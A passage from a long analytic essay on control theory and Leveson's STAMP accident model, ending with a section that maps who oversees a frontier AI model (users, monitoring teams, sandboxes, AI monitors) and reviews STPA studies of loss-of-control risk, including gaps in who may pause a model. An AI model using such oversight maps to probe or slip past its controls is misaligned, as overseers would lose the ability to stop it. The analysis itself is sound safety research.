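If the regulator always gives *r*₂ in *s*₂ but chooses its response by coin toss in *s*₁, outcome *a* occurs three-quarters of the time and *b* one quarter, so the entropy is about 0.81 bits. If it always gives *r*₁ in *s*₁ instead, the outcome is always *a* and the entropy falls to zero.

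The proof generalises this step. Its main lemma states that when a regulator has achieved the lowest possible entropy, all its responses to a particular event lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that it sometimes answered an event with a response that leads to *a* and sometimes with one that leads to *b*, where *a* is at least as common overall as *b*. Choosing the first response slightly more often and the second slightly less would make the two outcomes' probabilities more unequal, which always lowers the entropy. The regulator would therefore not have achieved the lowest possible entropy.

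The regulator may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. This does no harm, but Conant and Ashby consider it unnecessarily complex. For each event, they pick one of these responses and have the regulator always use it, which leaves the entropy unchanged. Every event now has exactly one response, so there is a mapping *h* with *r* = *h*(*s*). The theorem is only that the simplest optimal regulator responds to events according to a fixed rule. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping *h*".

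### A regulator that always produces the disaster

In the two-state system, a regulator that gives *r*₁ in *s*₁ and *r*₂ in *s*₂ always produces *a*, and one that swaps the two responses always produces *b*. Both follow a fixed rule and produce outcomes with zero entropy. If *a* is a safe landing and *b* is a crash, a control tower that crashes every aircraft is, by this measure, as good a regulator as one that lands them all safely. The 2024 explanation of the theorem gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F (177 °C).

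Conant and Ashby knew that very different sets of outcomes could share the lowest entropy. They set this possibility aside because, as they correctly said, it would complicate the proof without changing it. But it means that the theorem has no place for the goal condition. Their first definition did include a goal, since it counted a regulator as good if every outcome belonged to a set *G* of good outcomes. They illustrated it with a hunter who has to hit a pheasant whatever the wind, the light and the angle of the bird. They then replaced this definition with one based on entropy, under which a hunter who always misses does as well as one who always hits.

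### A rule of response is not a process model

The mapping *h* can also be constant. Suppose that *r*₁ led to *a* in both states. A regulator that always gave *r*₁ would then be optimal and as simple as possible, but its responses would reveal nothing about the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *General agents contain world models* and do not accept a fixed rule as meaningful evidence of a model. In the original two-state table, the response does reveal the state, but only because of the table's entries, which the theorem doesn't guarantee in other cases.

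Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator which merely copied its input would also count as a model. Wentworth also found that Conant and Ashby solve a different problem from the one they describe. They describe a regulator that receives information about whatever disturbs the system and has to work out a response, but their proof makes the response depend directly on the system event *s*, as if the regulator knew it perfectly. The theorem therefore assumes that the regulator can observe the system, which Leveson treats as a separate condition.

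In Leveson's terms, *h* is a control algorithm, and such an algorithm consults a process model. The process model has to represent how the process can change, but the theorem includes no change over time, only one event that leads to one response and one outcome. The theorem also covers only optimal regulators. A safe controller does not have to be optimal, since it can let the process vary freely within the safe region.

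Conant and Ashby admit in the paper that a regulator can be just as successful without being a model, although they call such regulators unnecessarily complex. They also say that adjusting the definitions of "model" and "isomorphism" could make almost any assertion true, including the one in their title. Yet in their summary they claim that the regulator must be isomorphic with the system, which would mean that each part of one corresponds to exactly one part of the other. The mapping *h* doesn't guarantee this, because it can assign the same response to many events. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) still describes good regulation as a one-to-one relationship.

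### When a regulator has to remember

Wentworth criticised the theorem but also worked out conditions under which a regulator does have to store a model. Suppose a night operator reads the instruments and leaves a note for the morning operator, who will see only the note and whatever new problem has come up, and must make the best possible decision. The night operator doesn't know what the problem will be and wants to keep the note as short as possible.

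If few problems can come up, a few instructions may be enough. But suppose the possible problems are so varied that for any two different assessments of the plant, some problem would call for different actions. The note then has to distinguish between all the assessments and, to be as short as possible, leave out everything else. Wentworth shows that it will contain exactly the probability of each state of the plant, given the night's readings (or the same information in another code). Such a note is a model in a much fuller sense than a rule of response, though it represents the plant's current state and not how the plant works. The result depends on all four conditions: the decisions are optimal, the information arrives in stages, as little of it as possible is stored, and the later tasks are varied enough.

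*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, which gives a limit that doesn't depend on any memory. A controller that observes the system can reduce entropy more than the best blind controller can, but by at most one extra bit for each bit of information that its actions carry about the system's state. In the two-state system, always giving *r*₁ leaves one bit of uncertainty in the outcome, as much as there was in the event. Removing that bit takes one bit of information, which is enough to tell *s*₁ from *s*₂. This is a sound reason to think that good control requires information about the process, but one bit about the system's state is far less than Leveson's process model contains.

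### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. Under this principle, a controller must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances if it is to cancel them completely and keep doing so when the process differs slightly from its design. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes the principle as applying when both the controlled process and the source of the disturbances are linear systems whose properties stay fixed over time.

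Suppose a room loses one degree a minute through its walls, and every minute the heater makes up half of the gap between the temperature and the set point. The room settles two degrees too cold, because half of that gap is the one degree the room loses each minute. Now suppose the controller also keeps a running total, to which it adds a tenth of the gap every minute, and the heater supplies this total on top of half the gap. The total keeps growing as long as the room is too cold and settles only when the gap is zero. By then the total alone replaces the one degree lost each minute.

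The total is a model of the heat loss in that it stays constant by itself when there is no gap, as the heat loss does. If the heat loss rose and fell with the time of day, the controller would need a component that oscillated in the same rhythm. An engineer could also add a fixed one degree a minute, but this would stop working as soon as someone opened a window and the heat loss changed.

The controller in this example models the disturbance, but not necessarily the room. Its model also differs from Leveson's process model in how it uses feedback. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point out that once regulation succeeds, the controller runs in step with its environment and further readings make no real difference. They also find one assumption in the more general versions of the principle hard to justify. Ruffini adds that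 nonlinear systems have no complete equivalent with the same guarantees.

Ruffini offers a theorem of his own that does not require linearity. He measures regulation by the length of the shortest computer program that could reproduce the system's output. A good regulator makes this program Δ bits shorter than it would be without regulation. Let *M* be the number of bits of information that the regulator and the system share. Ruffini shows that if one treats shorter programs as more probable, the probability of any particular pair of system and regulator is at most a constant times 2^(*M* − Δ). Every bit by which *M* falls short of Δ therefore halves this limit. This is an argument that successful regulators probably share structure with what they regulate. But his measure has the same weakness as the entropy measure, because a temperature stuck at 350 °F is as easy to describe as one stuck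 at 70.

### Reading beliefs into a regulator

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines success in a way that suits safety better. It starts with a good set *G*, which contains the acceptable combinations of the regulator's state and the environment's state. The regulator is good if *G* contains a non-empty set *R* that the combined state never leaves once it is there. This is very close to a safety constraint.

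They then show that an observer can interpret any such regulator as having beliefs about its environment. When the regulator is in state *x*, the observer takes it to believe that the environment is in one of the states that *R* pairs with *x*. In symbols, the beliefs are ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *R*}. (This ψ has nothing to do with the outcome function in the 1970 paper.)

For example, suppose a thermostat must keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. The room warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. The sensor reports only whether the temperature is below 22. If it is, the thermostat turns the heating on. Otherwise, it turns the heating off. One possible *R* pairs the "on" state with 19, 20 and 21 degrees, and the "off" state with 22 to 25. An observer can therefore say that a thermostat in the "on" state believes the room is at 19, 20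 or 21.

These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thought the room was at 19, 20 or 21 and heated it for a minute would expect 20, 21 or 22. If the sensor then reported "below 22", only 20 and 21 would remain. The thermostat stays "on", which the observer still interprets as 19, 20 or 21. This set includes 19, which is now impossible, but it also includes the true temperature. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting. The general proof is the same check. Because the system never leaves *R*, the next state of the environment is always among those that the next beliefs allow, and because *R* lies inside *G*, all of those states are acceptable.

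The theorem covers every good regulator in a deterministic world that changes in steps, and it fixes the problem of the reliable disaster, since the crash is not in *G*. But the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can attribute to it the unchanging belief that the door is somewhere in *R*. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They stress that the model is partly the observer's choice, and they reject the conclusion that designers must begin by building one. So their theorem shows that every good regulator has a model, but a designer learns little from it about what to put inside a controller.

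### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind show that some agents need a substantive model. They consider an agent that can carry out many different instructions, each specifying up to *n* subgoals to reach in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every instruction, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent observes them fully, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities of moving between them do not change.

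Someone who can watch such an agent choose can work out those probabilities. Suppose a robot has an unknown probability *P* of opening a certain door on each attempt. It is told to succeed either at most *k* times or more than *k* times in its next 100 attempts, and to show by its first action which it is aiming for. A competent robot picks the more likely option, so it aims for "more than *k*" when *k* is small and "at most *k*" when *k* is large. If it switches when *k* is around 70, *P* must be about 0.7.

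Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.075 when *n* = 101, and a tenth of that when *n* = 10,001. So the longer the sequences an agent can handle, the more accurate the model contained in its behaviour. The researchers tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes does not happen, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

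The original theorem's main limitation was that it assumed a fully observed environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly observed environments and to agents that act at random, provided that δ is below one half. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

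The model that these theorems recover lists how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It covers the ways the state can change, which is one of the three things Leveson requires. Richens and colleagues note that the agent might not use this model to plan, since they prove only that its behaviour contains the information. They also prove that an agent that only has to bring about the right next state does not need such a model to do so perfectly.

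An interlock that keeps a water valve open whenever a catalyst valve is open has a single task, so it falls outside the theorem. Operators dealing with an unforeseen accident are much closer to the agents Richens and colleagues describe, because they may have to bring the plant to safety by a sequence of steps they have never tried. Wentworth's argument also depends on the variety of later tasks. Together these results suggest that the need for a model grows with the range of situations a controller has to handle.

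### Control without a model

Supporters of perceptual control theory think that even people do most of their controlling without calculating actions from a model. In this theory, an organism acts to keep what it perceives close to what it wants to perceive. Bourbon and Powers (1993), in *Models and their worlds*, tested the theory on a simple task in which a person uses a handle to keep a cursor on a moving target. They compared three simulations of the person. In the first, the stimulus determined the action. The second calculated the movements that had produced the right result before and repeated them. The third was a feedback loop that responded to the gap between cursor and target.

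Bourbon and Powers fitted the feedback loop to a person's performance with a target that moved regularly. They then made the target move irregularly, and finally added a random disturbance to the cursor as well. With the same settings, the loop still predicted the person's handle movements accurately. It needs no information about what is pushing the cursor, because it only has to correct the gap between the cursor and the target. They conclude that organisms built like the other two simulations could survive only in an implausibly stable world.

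This is good evidence against controllers that calculate their actions in advance and ignore what happens next. Leveson's controllers differ because they use feedback to keep the process model up to date. Bourbon and Powers also built the rival simulations themselves, because their opponents had not produced any that could predict behaviour from moment to moment.

The loop does depend on one fact about the world, the direction in which the handle moves the cursor. In an earlier experiment, Powers and a colleague, Richard Marken, secretly reversed this direction while people were tracking. A loop that corrects half of the gap at each step normally shrinks a gap of 1 to 0.5 and then 0.25. After a reversal, the same loop increases it to 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4. Both the people and the simulated loop moved the cursor further and further from the target in this way for about 0.4 seconds.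 The people then regained control, but the simulation did not until Marken and Powers added a second level, which detected the growing gap and reversed the loop's response.

One could describe the second level either as updating a very small model, with a single entry for which way the handle works, or as just another feedback loop. Leveson would probably choose the first description, because she accepts a model that designers have embedded in the control logic, and her thermostat's model includes the fact that heating raises the temperature. But if a fact built into the wiring counts as a model, nearly every working controller has one, and the model condition rules out very little. If the controller must instead hold a representation that it consults and updates, the condition rules out more, but simple feedback loops are exceptions to it.

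Conant and Ashby called such loops error-controlled and considered them primitive, because a loop that reacts only to errors must always let some error occur first. In their example, a cow's brain increases heat production when its blood cools. The cow also has sensors in its skin, so if cold air blows past, its body reacts before the blood has cooled, and the temperature in the brain rises. Acting on the cause of an error gives better control, but it requires some knowledge, learned or inherited, of what the cause will do.

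### What accidents add

Leveson also supports the model condition with accident investigations. In her cases, people or software acted reasonably given a false model of the process. The models used by the Mars Polar Lander's software and the captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* were wrong about the current state, while those of the operators and designers at Moerdijk were wrong about how the process could change.

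Such cases show that a false model is dangerous to a controller that relies on it, but not that every controller needs a model. A doorstop has no model, so it cannot fail in this way. The cases are also a selected sample, because investigators study accidents and rarely count the voyages on which a captain was mistaken and nothing happened. False models are also easy to find in hindsight. If a captain leaves harbour with the doors open, investigators can infer that he probably thought they were shut, since most captains would not knowingly sail with them open.

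Leveson's standard of completeness makes the model condition harder to test. If a model is complete enough only when its use breaks no constraint, any accident that follows from a controller's decision can count as evidence that the model was incomplete. A fairer test would measure the model first. Researchers could ask operators to predict how a plant will respond to various actions, then see whether those who predict badly also control it badly. Leveson's case studies cannot provide this comparison because they start from the accident.

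The better argument for the condition is that a controller without a model needs time. It can manage if errors stay small long enough for it to notice and correct them, and if it pushes in the right direction. At 40 metres above the ground, the Mars Polar Lander had no time to notice that its engines were off and restart them. At the Moerdijk plant, the pressure rose too quickly to correct, so someone had to know beforehand that the catalyst might react.

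## Which condition each class of control flaw violates

Leveson's 2004 paper also sorts the flaws that can make a controller fail into classes. Most of these classes violate at least one of the four conditions, but the conditions don't cover everything a controller needs. A controller that meets all four can still choose the wrong action, and two controllers that both meet them can work against each other.

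### The 2004 classification

Leveson derived the classes from the parts of the control loop, not from the four conditions. The controller may give wrong commands or none, the commands may not take effect, or the feedback may be missing or wrong. She divided the controller's flaws into four classes: unidentified hazards, a bad control algorithm, a wrong process model, and poor coordination with other controllers. That makes six classes in all, and they apply at every level from a valve to a legislature. The classes and causes in the table below are Leveson's, but the conditions matched to them are an interpretation.

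| Class of flaw and its number | Causes | Condition violated | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified hazards (1.1) | None listed | Goal | Nobody told the programmers of the English reactor that water must flow before catalyst |
| Inadequate control algorithm (1.2.1) | Wrong from the start, unchanged when the process changed, or changed wrongly | None directly | A manager hires until a backlog of orders has gone, and then has too many staff |
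| Wrong process model (1.2.2) | Wrong from the start, wrongly updated, or no allowance for delays and measurement errors | Model | Software treats an aircraft on the ground as flying, and raises the landing gear |
| Poor coordination (1.2.3) | Controllers share a process or a boundary | None, if one looks at each controller alone | Two departments of a steelworks each wait for the other to repair a signal |
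| Inadequate execution (2) | Communication flaw, actuator fault or delay | Action | The relief valve at Three Mile Island sticks open |
| Inadequate or missing feedback (3) | Absent from the design, communication flaw, delay or sensor fault | Observability | The cockpit display at Cali leaves out navigation points behind the aircraft, including the one the crew is looking for |

In 2004 Leveson linked only the process model class to a numbered condition. The links for execution and feedback are easy to supply from Leveson's 2011 book, which ties those conditions to the control and feedback channels. Linking unidentified hazards to the goal condition takes one more step. In STAMP, a controller's goal consists of safety constraints, which engineers derive from hazards. If nobody has identified a hazard, the controller has no constraint against it and therefore no goal that would make it act.

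Even these four pairs do not match exactly. An organisation can know about a hazard and still give it too little priority. This violates the goal condition, but the 2004 list has no separate class for it. Stringfellow's doctoral thesis, *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors* (2010), which Leveson supervised, gives the example of hospitals that tried to become more cost-effective by taking in more patients without adding staff or equipment. This put patients at greater risk, and treating the resulting harm raised costs again. Stringfellow's own classification includes wrongly prioritised goals.

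The execution class is also narrower than the action condition. It covers commands that get lost or have no effect, but not a controller that never had a suitable command to give. For example, an inspector who finds a dangerous plant but has no power to close it does not meet the action condition, yet this is not an execution flaw because there was no command to execute.

### A bad rule with everything else in place

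The four conditions specify what a controller needs to have, and the control algorithm determines how the controller uses it. A controller can therefore meet all four conditions and still control the process badly.

Stringfellow describes a common case in which managers want to reduce a backlog of orders but cannot directly set how fast the work gets done. They can only hire or dismiss people, and they tend to overshoot. Suppose a company has 100 more unfilled orders than it wants, and each extra worker clears ten more orders a month. Every month the manager hires one worker if the backlog is above the target and dismisses one if it is below. The excess falls from 100 to 90, 70, 40 and then zero. But by now there are four extra workers, so the next month the backlog falls to 40 below the target. The manager starts dismissing people one at a time, and five months after reaching the target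 the backlog is 100 orders below it.

This manager has a goal, can hire and dismiss workers, sees the backlog every month, and may know exactly how many orders a worker clears. The fault is in the rule, which is based on the size of the backlog but not on how fast it is shrinking.

One could reply that the rule belongs to the manager's process model, since Leveson includes "control laws" in the model. She has moved the boundary between the model and the control algorithm. In 2004 she wrote that different delays require different models. Her 2011 book has nearly the same sentence in its discussion of algorithms, but with "control algorithms" in place of "models". An analyst could therefore file a badly handled delay under either class.

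However, stretching the model condition to include the algorithm for choosing actions would make it much less informative. It would then require the controller to respond correctly, when the four conditions are meant to be what a controller needs in order to do that. It is clearer to keep the algorithm separate and accept that the four conditions do not cover it.

### The 2002 collision over southern Germany

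The collision avoidance system TCAS and an air traffic controller can both give instructions to the same pilot. On 1 July 2002 they gave opposite instructions. A Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots and a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board were flying at about 36,000 feet near the town of Überlingen. The control centre in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed what happened from cockpit and ground recordings for its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

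Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic. Seven seconds later, the controller in Zurich began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds after that, as the Tupolev started down, TCAS advised its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. A pilot in the Tupolev pointed out the advice to climb, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended, and they collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

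Leveson's book presents this as a failure of coordination. If both crews had followed TCAS, or both had followed the controller, the aircraft would have missed each other. TCAS and the controller each had the goal of keeping the aircraft apart, a way to direct the pilots, information about where the aircraft were, and a model of how aircraft move. On this description, both met all four conditions, and the danger came only from combining the two.

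The actual accident was more complicated. According to the BFU, one immediate cause was that air traffic control did not notice in time that the aircraft were getting too close. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead on their right, when it was on their left. A control centre in Karlsruhe had received an automatic alert about two minutes before the collision, but Aviation Safety Network reports that its controller could not reach Zurich by telephone. The controller in Zurich therefore had poor information even about the aircraft.

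He also had no direct information about the advice from TCAS. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, identifies this gap from a diagram of who controls and informs whom. The pilots could have told him by radio. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the Tupolev's crew never mentioned that TCAS had advised them to climb, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

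Whether this violates the observability condition depends on what counts as the state of the process. If the state is only the position and speed of the aircraft, it doesn't include the advice from TCAS. But control theorists define the state as everything needed to predict what the system will do next, and nobody can predict where the Boeing will be in 30 seconds without knowing that TCAS has just advised its crew to descend. By this definition, conflicts between controllers often violate the observability condition for at least one of them, because that controller can't see what the other has ordered.

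Even full information would not prevent every conflict. Two people who meet in a corridor may both want to get past, be able to step aside, see each other clearly and know how people walk, yet still step to the same side because they lack a shared rule, such as keeping left. Pilots who receive contradictory instructions also need such a rule. According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, holds that TCAS advice takes precedence over nearly everything except dangers such as hitting the ground. Under that rule, the Tupolev's pilots would have climbed even if nobody in Zurich had known why.

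### Whether the violation lies at a higher level

Someone defending the four conditions as complete can reply that a higher controller is at fault for a bad algorithm or a conflict. Designers write the algorithms, and managers or regulators decide who has authority over what. By this argument, they would have prevented the flaw in the lower controller if they had met the four conditions themselves.

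The reply works quite well for the 2002 collision. BFU found that the rules on TCAS from the international aviation body ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. These organisations had the power to set a clear order of priority. In her 2004 analysis of TCAS, Leveson likewise says that its designers have to resolve the conflict, perhaps by requiring pilots always to follow TCAS. She adds that this rule creates a new hazard for the designers to examine, because a pilot may not follow it.

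It also works for the steelworks in the table, where Leveson draws on the psychologist Jacques Leplat. A signal was supposed to show the transport workers the state of the blast furnace. When it stopped working, each department expected the other to fix it. Neither was clearly responsible, and only a manager above both could have settled the matter. Leveson reports a suggestion that such trouble becomes more likely the more levels of management separate the workers from a common manager, because the distance makes communication harder.

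But moving up a level does not always turn the flaw into a violation. The managers of air traffic control in Zurich had for years tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested. They presumably knew about this, and they could have forbidden it. They may have ranked safety too low, which would violate the goal condition. Or they may have given safety enough priority but misjudged how many controllers it required. That could be a wrong model or simply a bad staffing rule, which would be the same exception one level higher.

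The reply can also be given after any accident. Someone higher up could always have prevented it with more information or foresight, so the claim that some condition failed somewhere can never turn out false. The claim is useful only when the analyst names the controller and the condition, and says what that controller would have needed beforehand. "ICAO had no rule for contradictory instructions" meets this standard, unlike "Management lacked an adequate model".

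Stringfellow instead lengthens the list of conditions. She writes that inadequate control actions by people and organisations all result from violating a "control requirement", and she lists five for an individual controller: an adequate goal, control algorithm, model of the process, model of the organisation, and coordination with other decision-makers. The algorithm and coordination are the two classes of control flaw that the four conditions leave out.

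Meeting all five of her requirements still does not guarantee control, because the result also depends on the rest of the loop. She concedes that a controller can meet them and fail because of something outside its control, for example, when it has to take a picture at a certain moment but the camera has no power. She treats such failures separately, as flaws in carrying out the control action.

### What changed in 2011

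In her 2011 book, Leveson still went round the loop but rearranged the classes into three main groups: the operation of the controller, the behaviour of actuators and controlled processes, and the coordination of several controllers. She added a class to the first group for unsafe inputs, which are wrong or missing instructions and information from elsewhere, usually a higher level.

Her example is an accident over northern Iraq in 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters and killed the 26 people on board. The fighters' new radios had a jam-resistant mode that the helicopters' older radios could not receive. The F-15 pilots had instructions to switch to an older mode for certain types of aircraft, but the list left out the Black Hawk, so following the instructions would not have let the helicopters hear them.

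Unidentified hazards are no longer a separate class. A controller in the middle of a hierarchy gets most of its safety constraints from above, so a missing constraint can now count as a missing input. This fits the goal condition better in one respect, because it covers constraints that somebody identified but never passed on, though it is a worse fit for hazards that nobody at any level has thought of.

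The text also no longer treats feedback as a separate class, although the diagram still shows flaws in the sensors and the feedback path. Leveson now discusses missing and inaccurate feedback as causes of an incorrect process model. This suits accidents such as Three Mile Island, where poor observation caused harm by producing a false model. But it makes it easier to overlook that the observability and model conditions call for different remedies, since more sensors alone would not have corrected the false belief at Moerdijk.

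The execution class grew to include the controlled process itself. A process may not respond to a correct command because a component has failed, it has no power, or there is a disturbance that the controller cannot handle. These all limit the controller's ability to affect the state, so they still fall under the action condition.

Leveson did not classify what she calls context, the values, pressures and working conditions that shape human decisions. She thought it was too early to do so, and warned that treating context as just another input would oversimplify its role. Context can still undermine the four conditions. Stringfellow gives the example of Korean Air in the 1990s, where younger pilots found it hard to question older captains and phrased their warnings so softly that communication in the cockpit suffered badly. The captain's colleagues could see the danger and could speak, but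 their deference kept the information from reaching him clearly, which weakened one of the four conditions, his ability to observe. The airline later trained its crews to communicate differently, and its safety record improved greatly.

### How one violation leads to another

Accidents usually involve more than one class of flaw. At least three contributed to the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open.

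The trouble began with coordination. The doors stayed open even though, according to Stringfellow, both the assistant bosun and the first officer were responsible for making sure they were closed. The circumstances that made one of them unavailable also affected the other, so neither was a reliable backup. Each may also have assumed that the other would do the job.

The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator for them, so he did not meet the observability condition. He then wrongly believed they were shut, which violated the model condition, so he ordered the ship to leave. The action condition held throughout. Because the ship responded to his orders, his false belief led to an accident.

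Each violation in this chain suggests a different intervention. Clearly assigning the job to one person would have made it more likely that somebody closed the doors. An indicator light would have let the captain see that they were still open. A reminder that open doors are dangerous would probably have changed nothing, because it addresses the goal condition, and there is no sign that the captain wanted to sail with the doors open.

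Control can also fail because of what the controller assumes when it has no information. Leveson's analysis of TCAS gives an example. TCAS gives no advice to climb or descend when the aircraft is less than 500 feet above the ground, so as not to disturb landings. If a pilot restarts the system in flight and the software begins with an altitude of zero, it will give no such advice until it receives an altimeter reading, although the pilot may think it is working normally. To prevent this, the modelling language that Leveson used encourages engineers to give every variable the starting value "unknown".

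The captain of the *Herald* could have treated the doors in the same way. If he had initially assumed their state was "unknown" instead of "shut", he would have waited for someone to report them closed. The ship would still have had no indicator, but the missing feedback would have delayed the ship instead of endangering it.

A wrong model can also cause missing feedback. If the ferry's designers never imagined that it might leave port with its doors open, their incomplete model helps explain why the captain had no feedback about the doors. Whether an analyst traces the accident to a failure of observation or to a wrong model therefore depends on whether the analysis begins with the captain or the designers.

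### Asynchronous evolution and Ariane 5

Some controllers meet all four conditions when they go into service but later stop meeting them. One common reason is what Leplat calls asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and other parts do not change to match. The change may be well designed, or the part may simply wear out.

The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost in this way on its first flight in 1996. Its inertial reference system, which measures how the rocket is moving and which way it is pointing, used software from the earlier Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, with a higher horizontal speed soon after launch. A number related to this speed rose above 32,767, the largest value that could fit in the 16 bits of memory reserved for it. The system then stopped working normally and sent out an error message.

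The software that steered the rocket read this message as data about which way the rocket was pointing. This made its process model wrong, so the software turned the nozzles of the boosters and main engine to correct a deviation that did not exist. The rocket broke up shortly afterwards.

For the steering software, the accident began with a loss of observability, because the measurements had stopped, and continued with a false model. For the engineers, it began with their own model, because they relied on an assumption about the trajectory that was true of Ariane 4 but not of Ariane 5. The old software had not deteriorated and would still have worked in Ariane 4, the rocket it was written for.

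In 2004 Leveson listed asynchronous evolution under both the control algorithm and the process model, but it can undermine any of the conditions. It undermined the goal condition for pacemakers. The original hazard analysis assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. When doctors later began to implant pacemakers in children, the old safety constraints no longer covered everything that could happen. Asynchronous evolution can also remove the ability to act, as when a worn valve no longer closes, or the ability to observe, as when a sensor drifts.

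Asynchronous evolution is therefore a way for a controller to stop meeting the four conditions, not a violation of a fifth. The conditions describe a controller at a particular time, so an analyst who checks them when a system launches learns little about the system five years later. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind a safety analysis where people can find them, watching for changes that make them false, and reporting those changes to the higher levels of control. For Ariane 5, this would have meant writing down the range of speeds for which the software was valid and comparing it with the new trajectory before launch.

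### A checklist with two gaps

The four conditions are not sufficient for safe control. The manager with the backlog and the two people in the corridor meet all four and still fail. The conditions are not always necessary either, as self-settling processes and simple feedback loops show. They come closest to being necessary when a process can become dangerous quickly and in many ways.

The four conditions are most useful as a checklist, provided that the analyst adds the two questions they leave out: whether the controller's rule for choosing actions is good, and who else is directing the same process. For each item, the analyst also has to ask what change would make the answer out of date.

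An analyst can use Leveson's classes to decide where in the loop to look, and the four conditions to identify what the controller lacked and therefore what to supply. The hazard analysis method STPA starts from four kinds of unsafe control: a wrong command, a missing command, a command at the wrong time, and one that stops too soon or lasts too long. The captain's order to leave Zeebrugge was a wrong command. That classification doesn't explain why he gave the order, and an investigator could easily stop there and blame him. Checking the conditions shows that he had the right goal and full power over the ship, but no information about the doors. It makes sense to look for the cause in a controller's judgement, or in the pressures that shaped it, only if all four conditions were met.

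The approach is weaker at finding flaws before an accident has happened. Stringfellow found her own, more detailed classification of human and organisational errors useful for understanding past accidents, but of limited use for social systems that had not yet had one. She therefore developed a separate set of prompts about the circumstances in which people work. Asking whether a manager's model might be wrong is not useful, because the answer is always yes. The analyst has to name a particular fact that the manager must know, such as whether a ferry's doors are shut, and then find out how the manager would learn it, how soon, and what the manager would assume if no report came.

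## Who controls an advanced AI system, with what goals and powers

### The control structure around a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Many people and organisations have some control over different aspects of such a model. A user can correct one running copy of the model, called an instance, but has no say in how the developer trains the next version. A regulator can fine the developer but cannot end a session. The table below outlines this safety control structure, starting with the controller closest to the model.

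| Controller | Process controlled | Actions available | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, or operator who builds a product on the model | One instance at work on a task | Give instructions, change permissions, end the session | The model's output and its account of what it did |
| Developer's monitoring team | All running instances | Stop an instance, replace its output, start an investigation | Automated alerts, summaries of sessions, reports from staff |
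| Developer's training team | The model itself | Retrain it | Test results and past incidents |
| Company leadership | The teams below, and decisions about release | Release, restrict or withhold a model | Reports from the teams |
| Outside evaluators | None directly | Report what they find | Whatever access the developer grants |
| Regulators | The company | Impose fines and, in the EU, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, risk summaries |

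Outside evaluators hardly count as controllers because, like a second thermometer in the thermostat example, they only report findings that someone else has to act on.

The model is a controlled process for everyone in the table, but it can also be a controller. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. A coding agent controls the code it writes, and other AI models may control the agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the control structure of a typical developer that uses a coding agent internally, based on laws and on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published about their safety measures. Only six of the fifteen controllers it lists are people or teams. Four are security mechanisms, such as the sandbox that limits what the agent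 can reach, and five are AI models that block risky actions, watch the agent, filter alerts or review code.

Some controls have no named owner. The public documents describe a power to pause or restrict a model already in use if confidence in it drops, but they don't specify who holds this power. They name an executive who may allow internal use of a model before its full audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the published structure has a controller who can expand deployment but none who can contract it. This somewhat overstates the gap, since they also list the same executive as deciding whether to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. They accept that these controls may have owners whom the companies have not disclosed. But if a company has not decided who may pause a model, it has the same flaw as the steelworks where each department waited for the other to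 repair the signal.

### What the STPA studies modelled and found

Researchers have applied STPA to frontier AI at several scales. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) studied a single loop in which people oversee a system that contains an AI. They listed how features of AI could cause each part of the loop to fail, as prompts for analysts. They tried the list on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb plots. The hazard is a plot that nobody identifies. The unsafe control actions include leaving a failing agent in service, withdrawing it too late, updating it unnecessarily, and putting it back into service while mistakenly believing it is safe.

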